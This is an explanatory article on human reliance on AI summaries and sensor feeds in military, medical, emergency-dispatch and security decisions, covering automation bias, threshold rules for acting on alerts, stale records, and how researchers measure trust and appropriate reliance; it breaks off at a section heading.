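# Human reliance on AI summaries and sensor feeds in high-stakes decisions

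## Sensor feeds, AI summaries and the decisions that rest on them

A sensor feed is a continuous stream of readings, images or detections from instruments, which software usually filters before a person sees it. An AI summary is a text or briefing in which an AI model condenses many records, messages or readings for a person who must make a decision. Both are decision aids, which give a person an alert, classification, summary or recommendation and leave the decision to that person. Military commanders, doctors, nurses, emergency dispatchers and security guards depend on such aids because they cannot see most of the events they have to act on and often have only minutes or seconds to decide.

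Psychologists and engineers have studied how people work with instruments and alarms since the 1940s, starting with radar. Summaries from language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text, reached workplaces that rely on such equipment only in the 2020s. These summaries are the last step in a series of machine processing steps, each of which discards some information.

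### From event to decision

In an imaginary case, a drone with an infrared camera films three trucks crossing a bridge shortly after two in the morning. An officer at a headquarters forty kilometres away has to decide before dawn whether to block the road beyond the bridge.

The camera records heat, from one angle and at one resolution, for as long as it points at the bridge. It does not record colour, sound or the road behind the hill. The officer already cannot tell a quiet road from one that nobody was filming, because both leave an empty record.

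Detection software then scores each warm shape in the video by how closely it resembles the categories its designers gave it, and passes on the shapes that score above a set threshold. Two of the trucks pass, but the third is half hidden behind some trees, scores just below the threshold and is dropped. From here on, the record holds the word "truck", a time and a position for each detection, so the officer sees neither the blurred picture nor how close the third shape came to passing. A lower threshold would have kept the third truck, but it would also have let through many cows wrongly labelled as trucks.

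Next comes a fusion system, a database that combines sources. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026) lists what AI can do to data at this stage. Gustave leads NATO's task force for the Maven Smart System, an American military data platform. Matching software links entries that probably describe the same object despite typing errors or different names, so that nobody counts one tank twice. Predictive models "guess" missing values from past patterns, for example fuel use from speed and terrain. Other software flags impossible entries, such as a truck moving at 500 miles an hour. These steps repair real faults in the data, but they can also hide something. Suppose a radio intercept mentions two lorries heading north at ten to two, and the system merges them with the two trucks on the bridge. If there were two convoys, the officer now sees only one. An estimated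 fuel figure also looks the same as a measured one unless the designers marked it as an estimate.

From these entries, a language model writes in the briefing that two enemy supply trucks crossed the northern bridge at about 02:00, heading north. It took "enemy" and "supply" from the intercept report and the time from the drone, but dropped the report's "probably". The officer can no longer see which source supports which word, whether the sources disagreed, or which records the model left out. Gustave's slides include a data lineage tool, which traces a value back to its origin and could help the officer recover this information. But an officer with ten minutes and forty such lines will not open it for many of them.

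The officer at the end of the chain reads the first lines closely and skims the rest. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph on military command systems, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI lets commanders and staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is. This helps if the assembled information is sound. But a staff officer assembling it by hand might have come across the blurred third shape, which interpretation cannot recover once it has been left out.

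Early labels also matter in chains without AI. Cottrell and Hsiung, in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety*, cite the criminologist Hal Pepinsky's finding that American patrol officers almost never reported an offence when the dispatcher had named none, or had sent them to an attempted or victimless one. The final record closely followed the first label, but this does not prove that officers simply deferred, since some dispatchers were presumably right that nothing criminal had happened. Cottrell and Hsiung add that a poorly trained dispatcher who works with automated transcription or triage may now feed bad data into systems that a whole agency relies on.

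### Where people work this way

Maven is the best-documented military example. It grew in 2021 out of a program that recognised objects in surveillance video, according to Breaking Defense (2025). It combines classified and public sources in one searchable database, which staff officers use to look up anything from a friendly unit's supplies to social-media reports of local unrest. This work used to take hours or days in incompatible databases. Recent upgrades added language models. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that by September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wants a "golden thread" that runs from sensor data through aggregation and visualisation to the decision (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported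 that officials put the volume at about 6 million pages of text a day and that every Marine Corps command has had access since October 2026. US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026).

ODIN, a Maven application, has changed how Marine units report their situation. Units used to write narrative reports, which each headquarters merged into its own. Since July 2026 they have entered structured data into ODIN instead. AI then aggregates the state of personnel, equipment and supplies into one dashboard, according to the announcement by the U.S. Marine Corps (2026), which presents ODIN as a future "single source of truth". The order itself, *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026), does not mention AI; it tells commanders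 to activate their licences and report through the application. Structured data are easier to add up and quicker to pass on, but a form has no obvious place to note that, although all the trucks are running, the drivers have not slept for two days.

Emergency dispatchers work mainly from what callers say. At the Summit Emergency Communications Center in Ohio, an AI tool called CORA listens to live emergency calls, puts questions on the dispatcher's screen and highlights the important ones, according to News 5 Cleveland's *AI is now listening to 911 calls in Summit County*. Snohomish County in Washington State is piloting the same tool, which can also log notes and addresses during calls there, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. Dispatch centers also receive sensor data. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?*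 (2025), an overview by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers gunshot detectors, wildfire sensors that share thermal images, and live transcription that raises an alert at certain keywords. The appeal of these tools is easy to understand, because dispatchers often run several separate applications across several screens during an emergency, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out.

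It is harder to say how far this has gone. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure combines centres that rely on a tool every night with centres that are only evaluating one, and it covers AI of every kind. The respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

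Hospitals have used sensor feeds for decades. Bedside monitors measure heart rate and blood oxygen, and software sounds an alarm for a nurse when a reading is outside set limits. Other programs combine vital signs and laboratory results into a score that warns of a patient's decline. More recently, hospitals have also used language models to draft notes from recorded consultations and condense long charts for doctors who have never met the patient.

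Security staff in a large building watch a similar mixture: door contacts, badge readers and cameras whose software flags a person in a corridor that should be empty. The guard usually sees a short clip and a label, and decides whether to send someone. Figures for private security are scarce. The nearest come from a 2026 survey of American first responders by Mark43, which sells software to police forces and emergency services. In that survey, 49% said they used AI to support live video surveillance and facial recognition, and 46% named summarising reports as a use. The respondents were not building guards, and Mark43 has an interest in reporting high numbers.

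### The basic concepts

An alarm that either sounds or stays silent, about an event that either happens or does not, has four possible outcomes. For a smoke detector they are these:

| | There is a fire | There is no fire |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | Hit | False alarm |
| The alarm stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

Moving an alarm's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A more sensitive smoke detector misses fewer fires but goes off more often for burnt toast.

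The base rate is how often the event a system looks for occurs among the cases it examines. If 10,000 people walk past a gate camera in a week and one of them is an intruder, the base rate is one in 10,000. At that rate, software that always caught the intruder and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would still produce about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

Trust is how far a person expects a decision aid to be right, and reliance is what the person does with its output. The two can differ. A nurse may believe that a monitor is nearly always wrong and still walk to the bed every time it sounds, because the ward's rules require it. A guard may think highly of the camera software and still check each clip on a slow night. Researchers therefore cannot use a questionnaire about trust in place of a record of what people did.

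Over-reliance means following an aid's output, or its silence, when it is wrong and the person could have known better, while under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an aid's output when it is right. Researchers call the psychological tendency behind over-reliance automation bias. People with this bias use an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves, as when a doctor reads "no fracture" on the screen and only glances at the X-ray. The tendency behind under-reliance is called algorithm aversion. It leads people to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, or that they know to be good. For example, a dispatcher might dismiss a prompt that the caller may be describing a cardiac arrest, but would have acted on the same words from a colleague.

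Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a pharmacist changes a correct dose because the software recommends a different one. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert or left something out, as when no warning appears and a pharmacist hands over two drugs that should not be taken together. A safeguard that makes people question the advice on the screen may do nothing to prevent omission errors.

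Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on, and it has three levels. A fire commander perceives that the temperature on the third floor is rising, understands that the fire has spread into the space above the ceiling, and anticipates that the roof will soon be unsafe. Sensor feeds mostly support perception. A summary often supplies the understanding, so its reader may hold an interpretation without having perceived anything that could contradict it.

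Latency is the time between an event and the moment the decision-maker learns of it. If an ambulance's position takes forty seconds to reach the dispatcher's map, the latency is forty seconds. A record is stale if it was true when someone made it but may no longer be. A count of free hospital beds made at six in the morning may reach the dispatcher at once and still be stale at noon. Gustave describes military supply planning with data that arrive once a day, so plans are often "stale" on arrival. A dashboard that refreshes every few seconds still shows stale data if nobody has updated the entries behind it.

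### Why a summary is harder to check than an alarm

A smoke alarm indicates a single event, and someone can check whether it was right. With enough such cases, an engineer can count the hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections and calculate how good the detector is. A summary contains many statements, and its reader also assumes that nothing else in the records matters for the decision. The summary doesn't state that assumption, so the reader can't test it by checking each sentence.

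Omissions in an AI summary are harder to catch than false statements. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts a case from Australia in which Draft One, a tool that drafts police reports, wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life. On the body-camera footage, the woman had said that there were no threats. An officer caught the error while testing the tool on a past case, with the footage at hand and no emergency under way. If the draft had instead left out a threat that the woman did describe, every sentence in it could have been true, and an officer who checked each one against the footage would have found nothing to correct. To notice an omission, a reader has to go through the original records, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

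Alarms also fail by staying silent, but a smoke detector's silence has a fairly definite meaning. Either the smoke in the room is below a certain level or the detector is broken, and a fire soon exposes a miss. When a patient summary doesn't mention a penicillin allergy, the chart may have no record of one, the model may have left it out, or the allergy may be recorded in another hospital's system that the model couldn't access. The doctor can't tell from the summary which of these happened. If the patient doesn't need penicillin on this visit, nobody learns that anything was missing.

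This limits what users can report about a tool's accuracy. When a journalist asked Samantha Fickes, the Summit center's deputy director, whether CORA had ever got something wrong, she said she was not aware of any instance. Fickes would probably have heard about absurd questions on the screen. But if CORA didn't suggest a useful question and the dispatcher didn't think of it either, nothing in the call would show that it was missed.

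What counts as an omission also depends on the decision. The third truck is a detail to an officer who wants to know whether the bridge still stands, but the main point to one who wants to know how much ammunition crossed it. Anyone scoring a summary must therefore first decide what it should contain, and two experts may disagree. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators may defer too much to articulate recommendations that give precise coordinates and rank targets. They describe this as a risk rather than a measured effect, and experiments can test whether fluent wording causes it.

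### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can use probability and decision theory to work out what a person should do with a report, given its reliability and the consequences of acting and of waiting. To measure how reliable actual reports are, they compare AI summaries with the records behind them and count what is missing, altered or made up, and they test sensors and alarms against events whose true state they know. Neither test requires anyone to make a decision based on the report. In experiments on decision-making, researchers give people advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and measure how far it moves their decisions. They use simulators and command exercises, which add time pressure and trained crews, to test whether people behave the same way when the work resembles the job.

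Studies of systems in everyday use show what happens on wards and in dispatch rooms, where true emergencies are rarer than in a laboratory and staff have used the aid for years. Investigators of accidents and near misses can reconstruct how a bad reading, a misleading display and a hurried person combined in one case, but they cannot tell how often the same combination caused no harm. Trials of remedies test whether a different display, a training course or a rule about double-checking makes people follow the aid less when it is wrong, and whether they then also follow it less when it is right.

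## When it is rational to act on a report

### The threshold rule

Suppose a scanner at the gate of a military base examines vehicles for hidden weapons. When it gives an alert, a duty officer can close the gate and call armed police, or let the vehicle in. Closing the gate on a harmless vehicle has a cost, C_F, in delay and disruption. Letting an armed vehicle in has a cost, C_M. If p is the probability that the vehicle carries a weapon, the expected cost of closing the gate is (1 − p) × C_F and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_M. The officer should act when doing nothing has the higher expected cost:

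p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss is 20 times worse than a false action, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. At a probability of 5%, the officer should close the gate every time, although 19 in 20 closures will be unnecessary. If a false action is 20 times worse than a miss, as it may be for an air strike, the threshold is 95.2%.

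Doctors know this rule from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula with B in place of C_M and H in place of C_F.

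The word "net" matters because some harm remains even when acting is right. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease does 95 units of harm, a detected and treated one still does 15, and an unneeded intervention does 5. Missing the disease therefore does 80 units more harm than catching it, and the threshold for acting is 5/85, or 5.9%. If a treated disease still did 85 units of harm, the threshold would rise to one in three. By the same reasoning, a warning justifies less action if it comes too late for anyone to help, however terrible the event.

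Doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the calculated ones. Djulbegovic and colleagues give several possible reasons: people do not always weigh expected outcomes as the theory assumes, analysts sometimes apply the formula to the wrong kind of problem, and patients may value harms and benefits differently. If a patient dreads bleeding twice as much as the standard calculation assumes, their threshold for taking a blood thinner is twice as high. Researchers can therefore call ignoring a 5% warning a mistake only if they know how the people affected valued the outcomes.

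### One alert, two alerts and one alert told twice

Suppose 100,000 vehicles come to the gate and 100 of them, or one in 1,000, carry a weapon. The scanner has a sensitivity of 95%, so it gives an alert for 95 of those 100. Its specificity is also 95%, so it gives a false alert for 5% of the 99,900 harmless vehicles, which is 4,995. Of the 5,090 alerts, 95 are true, or 1.9%. These round numbers are illustrative, and measured false-alarm rates vary widely between kinds of sensor. An alert makes a weapon almost 19 times as likely, but 1.9% is still less than half the officer's 4.8% threshold. On this alert alone, the officer should leave the gate open.

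A chemical sensor with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the scanner's, then tests the same 5,090 vehicles. It flags about 90 of the 95 armed ones and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless ones. When both devices flag a vehicle, the probability of a weapon is 90 in 340, or about 27%, and the officer should act.

Suppose instead that the second report is a line in an AI summary of the shift that reads "possible weapon in vehicle at north gate". The language model writes this line whenever the scanner gives an alert, true or false, so it appears for all 95 true alerts and all 4,995 false ones. The probability that the alert is true therefore stays at 1.9%. An officer who treats the summary as independent evidence will put the probability at 27% and close the gate, and about 98 of every 100 such closures will be in response to a false alert.

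Many real pairs of reports fall between these cases, because two detectors may share a camera or two analysts may have read the same cable. If the chemical sensor repeated half of the scanner's false alerts, agreement would raise the probability only to 3.5%. Agreement would raise it to the officer's 4.8% threshold only if the sensor repeated no more than about 36% of those alerts. The officer therefore needs to know how often the second report would have appeared if the first one was wrong, and briefings rarely include that figure.

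Repeated reports from one source feel like confirmation, partly because agreement is usually good evidence in daily life. If two neighbours who haven't spoken to each other both smell gas, there is probably a leak. This reasoning can work well when people know who talked to whom. But in a control room, an officer may see one alert as a red box on a map, read it in a summary, and then hear it from a colleague who has read the summary. These look like three observations because the wording and timing differ. Familiarity adds to the effect, since psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have met it before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect.

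The absence of an alert from the scanner is much stronger evidence than an alert. Of the 94,910 vehicles that pass without an alert, five carry a weapon, or about one in 19,000.

### Records that go stale

In the simplest model of staleness, a recorded fact is equally likely to change at any moment, at a rate of r per year, so the probability that the record is still true after t years is exp(−rt). For example, if the rate is 3% a year, a seven-year-old record has about an 81% chance of still being true. A stale record was behind the decision to use force in the 2026 strike on Minab, Iran.

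Under this model and the threshold rule, how long a record remains usable depends on the decision. A commander who needs to be 95.2% sure before ordering a strike can rely on such a record for about 20 months, assuming it was certainly true when it was made. A planner who needs only an even chance can use the same record for 23 years. An expiry date that the database sets without regard to the decision will therefore be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

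Summaries make the problem worse because they combine records. If a briefing relies on ten facts, each seven years old and changing independently, the chance that all ten are still true is about 12%. If the language model writes them all in the present tense, the reader cannot tell how old they are.

The model's weakest assumption is that the rate of change, r, is constant. Buildings rarely change use in peacetime but may do so within days in a war. An organisation can estimate r by rechecking a random sample of old records and counting how many are out of date, but a rate measured in quiet years will be too low in a crisis.

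### When checking pays

The officer at the gate can also have someone search the vehicle before deciding. Checking is worthwhile when it prevents more expected loss than the delay causes.

If a false closure counts as a loss of 1 unit, a miss counts as a loss of 20. After a single alert, the officer would let the vehicle in, with an expected loss of 0.37 (1.9% of 20). After two independent alerts, the officer would close the gate, with an expected loss of 0.73 (the 73% chance that the closure is unnecessary). A search that always gave the right answer would remove those losses. If holding the vehicle for a search counts as a loss of 0.5, the officer should order a search after two alerts but not after a single alert.

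With that loss from searching, the officer should let a vehicle in when the probability of a weapon is below 2.5%, search it between 2.5% and 50%, and close the gate without a search above 50%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* describes the same structure in medicine. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat at once above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. The middle range narrows as delay becomes more harmful, and in the vehicle example it disappears when the loss from searching exceeds 0.95. An emergency dispatcher who hears signs of cardiac arrest is close to having no middle range, because a few minutes' delay can do nearly as much harm as sending nobody. A fallible check is worth less than a perfect one, and any check is worth nothing if no result could change the decision.

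Under this rule, it is almost never worth searching a vehicle that caused no alert, because the expected benefit is about a thousandth of the harm from a false closure. The officer can follow the rule perfectly and still let in five armed vehicles in every 100,000, so an omission error does not by itself prove that someone was careless.

The reader of a summary also has to decide how long to check it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI draft that may contain one serious error. If there is an error, the worker finds it after five minutes on average. Repairing it takes ten minutes, while an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. Checking therefore saves time overall only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, which is 5/(600 − 10). Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate: about 12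 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong, and less than one minute if 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in them. Improving the AI therefore saves the worker time, but it does not make the finished work more accurate until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. This result depends on the assumed pattern of search. When Lijo tried other patterns, the share of drafts that went out with an error changed with the quality of the AI.

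The model also accounts for how hard omissions are to find. If a reader needed an hour on average to find an omission by going through the original records, checking for omissions would be worthwhile only if more than 10% of summaries had a serious one. A tool that linked each part of the source file to the summary sentence that covers it would lower that threshold by making the search faster.

In this model, workers can lose more time by underestimating the AI's error rate than by overestimating it. If the true error rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the later damage is counted. A worker who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses only seven minutes. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find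 no errors.

The person who checks a report is often not the one harmed if it is wrong. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models a person who gains γ for a right decision, loses β for a wrong one and spends effort λ on working out the answer alone. This person does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least their own chance minus λ/(γ + β). If λ is 5% of γ + β, a doctor who would be right 90% of the time gains by accepting advice that is right 86% of the time. That choice is rational for the doctor, but it lowers the patient's chance of a right decision, and the patient doesn't benefit from the saved effort.

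### Theories of why people depart from the rules

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where automatic controls did the routine work and a person took over when something went wrong. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, and then ask that same operator to watch the automation. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that people can effectively watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Keeping a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, and operators need time to understand the current situation. In manually run plants, they came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

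This theory predicts that people will be worst at taking over from the most reliable systems, because those systems give them the least practice. Operators of the best systems may therefore need the most training. The theory also predicts that a commander who receives only finished summaries will struggle when the summaries stop. Bainbridge also noted that when a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its steps in real time and can judge only whether its answer looks acceptable. Someone reading a 200-word summary of 6,000 records can likewise do little more than judge whether the summary looks acceptable.

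In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency (poor monitoring of an automated system) and automation bias to how people distribute attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling well, and each uneventful hour strengthens the habit. This account predicts that complacency will appear mainly under heavy workload, that it will affect both experts and beginners, and that neither practice nor instructions to be careful will remove it. It also allows that someone may look at the right display without taking in what it shows.

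A theory of attention does not require that operators consciously decide to trust the machine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the decline in monitoring, as well as the effects of varying the automation's reliability and of returning control to the operator from time to time. The simulation makes it plausible that complacency comes from ordinary learning, though other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

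Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls the response to an alarm that sounds "compliance" and the response to one that stays silent "reliance", a narrower use of that word than the common one. A nurse complies by walking to the bed when the monitor sounds, and relies on it by staying away when it is silent. If these are separate habits, false alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and missed events should mainly weaken reliance. Nurses on a ward could then ignore most alarms and also never look at a patient whose monitor is quiet, and a single score for "trust in the monitor" would hide both problems.

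In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues similarly distinguish wrong advice from missing advice. They let an aid work correctly for a long run, then studied what people did at its first failure of either kind.

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency, after many false alarms, to respond less often or more slowly to all alarms, including true ones. This is partly reasonable, since the officer at the gate should ignore a single alert that has only a 1.9% chance of being true. But under the threshold rule, people should respond to all alarms of equal reliability and stakes, or to none. Someone who answers 30% of such alarms because about 30% are true is instead doing what psychologists call probability matching.

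People do not always stop responding to bad alarms. *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an experiment in which students judged visual signals in a task that resembled running a factory, with the help of a warning light. The light carried useful information for some groups and none for others. The students adjusted only partly to the light's quality and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end, whereas a simple cry-wolf account predicts that they would learn to ignore them. This result may not apply to nurses, who hear bad alarms for years rather than for one short laboratory session.

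### Is rare checking a bias?

The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the problem may lie in the design of the system. A person with several displays can look at only one at a time. If a nurse's best plan is to check a certain screen once a minute, and each fault shows on it for ten seconds, the nurse will miss five faults in six while doing the job as well as anyone could. On this view, a person is complacent only if they look less often than the best plan requires, and a count of missed faults cannot establish that.

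Applying this standard requires calculating the best plan. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did so for a flight simulation in which a machine handled one of several tasks. The best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. People who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than that pattern, which seems to support the charge of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

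The calculation also shows that whether a drop in checking counts as rational or biased can depend on the model. In Lijo's model, a rational worker checks less as the AI improves, while in the flight simulation reliability made no difference. The tasks differ, and so do the costs that each model assigns to looking and to missing something. Rarely checking a reliable aid therefore does not by itself show bias, as the objection holds. But the objection does not explain why students kept following a useless warning light, since they had nothing to gain from it.

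People may miss an aid's errors because they trust it too much or because they care too little about the task to check. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from a record of errors alone. They also need to know how often the aid fails, how often the person believes it fails, how much the person loses by missing an error and by checking for one, and where the person looked. Eye-tracking or a log of opened files can show where the person looked. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants used AI on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The published data fit both explanations, since the consultants may have trusted the AI too much or cared too little about the exercise to check it.

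An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing one condition at a time. If people check more after learning the aid's true error rate, they had misjudged it. If they check more when errors cost them more, they were saving effort. Holstein and colleagues found something like the second pattern among 180 people classifying blurred images. A bonus for correct independent answers, paid only where the AI was unsure, reduced over-reliance. This shows that incentives were part of the reason, but not that participants had been checking the optimal amount before. If a lighter workload increases checking but neither information nor higher stakes does, the attention theory is the better explanation.

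Even a perfectly rational checker can go wrong if the evidence about the aid is one-sided. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who either solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or check it, then update their belief about the AI from the outcome. In this model, over-reliance means that the population stops checking and simply accepts the AI's answers. The updating works only if users see the outcome. A doctor who never learns what a patient summary left out will count each incomplete summary as a success, and will seem to have good reason to check the next one less.

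## How trust, reliance and failure are measured

A doctor who rarely checks AI summaries may believe they are nearly always right, or may doubt them but have no time to check. To tell these cases apart, researchers measure what people think of an aid separately from what they do with it, and compare both with how often the aid is right.

### Questionnaires about trust

The best-known trust questionnaire began as work for the US Air Force. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) set out the scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* and published it in a journal in 2000. They grouped words that people connect with trust in machines and drew 12 statements from two clusters, one for trust and one for distrust. Earlier questionnaires had no such empirical basis and did not separate trust from distrust, according to *Towards an empirically determined scale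 of trust in computerized systems*. Respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all 12.

Expert reviewers in *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires for robot research, point out that the developers of the Trust in Automated Systems Survey tested single words but published whole statements. The developers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings, so an average of 4.5 doesn't show that a person trusts a system more than they distrust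 it. Comparisons between two groups that fill in the same form are safer, as long as the skew affects both equally.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the 12-question scale on modern AI in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In each of their first two studies, 270 people read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a medical app. The description presented the system as good or bad at its job, or as fair or unfair to its users. Trust scores were clearly higher for the better systems. Trust scores, age, general attitudes and the description together accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how far people said they would use the system. Because answering 12 questions interrupts work, McGrath and colleagues also made a three-statement short form covering the respondent's confidence in the AI, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust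 it. The short form performed about as well as the full scale. Nobody in these studies used a system, so the results concern stated intentions.

Behaviour follows such statements much less closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The two percentages come from different questions and tasks, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Part of the gap probably arises because people who rate trust and intention minutes apart, on the same kind of seven-point scale, tend to give matching answers.

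Average trust can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes. In an experiment reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), people who saw explanations of the AI's advice rated their trust at 4.40 out of 7, and people who did not rated it at 4.45. But the first group corrected 39% of their mistakes when the AI was right, compared with 30% in the second group. Someone who tracked only trust scores would have missed this difference, though the scores can still help explain why people behave as they do.

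### Answering first, then seeing the advice

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person and the AI already agree. A guard who labels a clip "intruder" after the software has done so may have followed the software or thought so anyway. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer, show the AI's advice, then ask again. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, state their confidence, look at the AI's verdict and decide whether to change their own. They chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, to get enough cases of both correct and incorrect advice.

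Suppose a guard sorts 100 camera clips into "intruder" and "no intruder" in this way, with these results:

| First answer | Software's label | Clips | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 24, stays wrong in 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Holds firm in 14, switches in 6 |
| Right | Right | 34 | Stays right in all 34 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Stays wrong in all 6 |

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the advice. Here it is 70%, but in 40 of those 70 matches the guard had already chosen the same answer before seeing the label. The switch fraction excludes these matches because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. Here it is 30 of 60, or 50%. Neither number depends on whether the advice was right.

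When answers are numbers, researchers use the weight of advice to measure reliance. It is the distance from a person's first answer to their final one, divided by the distance from the first answer to the advice. If a dispatcher expects an ambulance to arrive in 10 minutes, the software estimates 20 and the dispatcher settles on 14, the weight is 4/10, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice and unstable when the two are close.

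To bring in correctness, Schemmer and colleagues sort the disagreements into four outcomes. When the first answer is wrong and the advice right, switching is correct AI reliance and staying put is under-reliance. When the first answer is right and the advice wrong, staying put is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. Two proportions follow:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches. The guard's is 24/40, or 0.60.
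- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm. The guard's is 14/20, or 0.70.

Researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because the two can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only highlighted features, but with lower relative self-reliance than no explanations.

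The two numbers together still don't show whether the guard is using the software well. The guard would be right about 54 clips alone and is right about 72 with the software, but the software alone is right about 74. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so this guard's reliance isn't appropriate, even though the guard gets 18 more clips right with the software than without it. A guard who copied every label would get two more clips right than this one, but would have a relative self-reliance of zero. The formulas also give a missed intruder and a needless alarm the same weight, although under the threshold rule for acting on a report, one may count twenty times as much as the other.

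Small samples make these measures imprecise. A relative AI reliance of 0.60 measured over 40 cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.74, and a relative self-reliance of 0.70 measured over 20 cases has an interval of about 0.48 to 0.85. Comparing people of different skill can also be misleading. An expert's few wrong first answers come mostly from hard cases, where correct advice may look wrong to anyone, so an expert can score lower than a beginner on relative AI reliance without being more stubborn. Both measures also require a first answer given before the advice, which nobody records in most real work. A dispatcher, for example, sees the prompt while the caller is still talking. Asking people to commit to an answer first may itself make them slower to give it up.

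Researchers also disagree about what to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, selected from 729 search results in two databases. Ten used the older definition, which counts anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer as over-relying, whatever they thought at first. Ten used the four outcomes of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used a scheme that classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental and calls switching to right advice "beneficial over-reliance". The choice of definition changes the results. By the older definition, the guard over-relied on 12 of the software's 26 wrong labels, or 46%. By the four outcomes, it was 6 of 20, or 30%, because that measure excludes the six clips in which the guard had made the same mistake unaided. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from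 two papers therefore needs to check the denominators first.

### Telling good advice from bad

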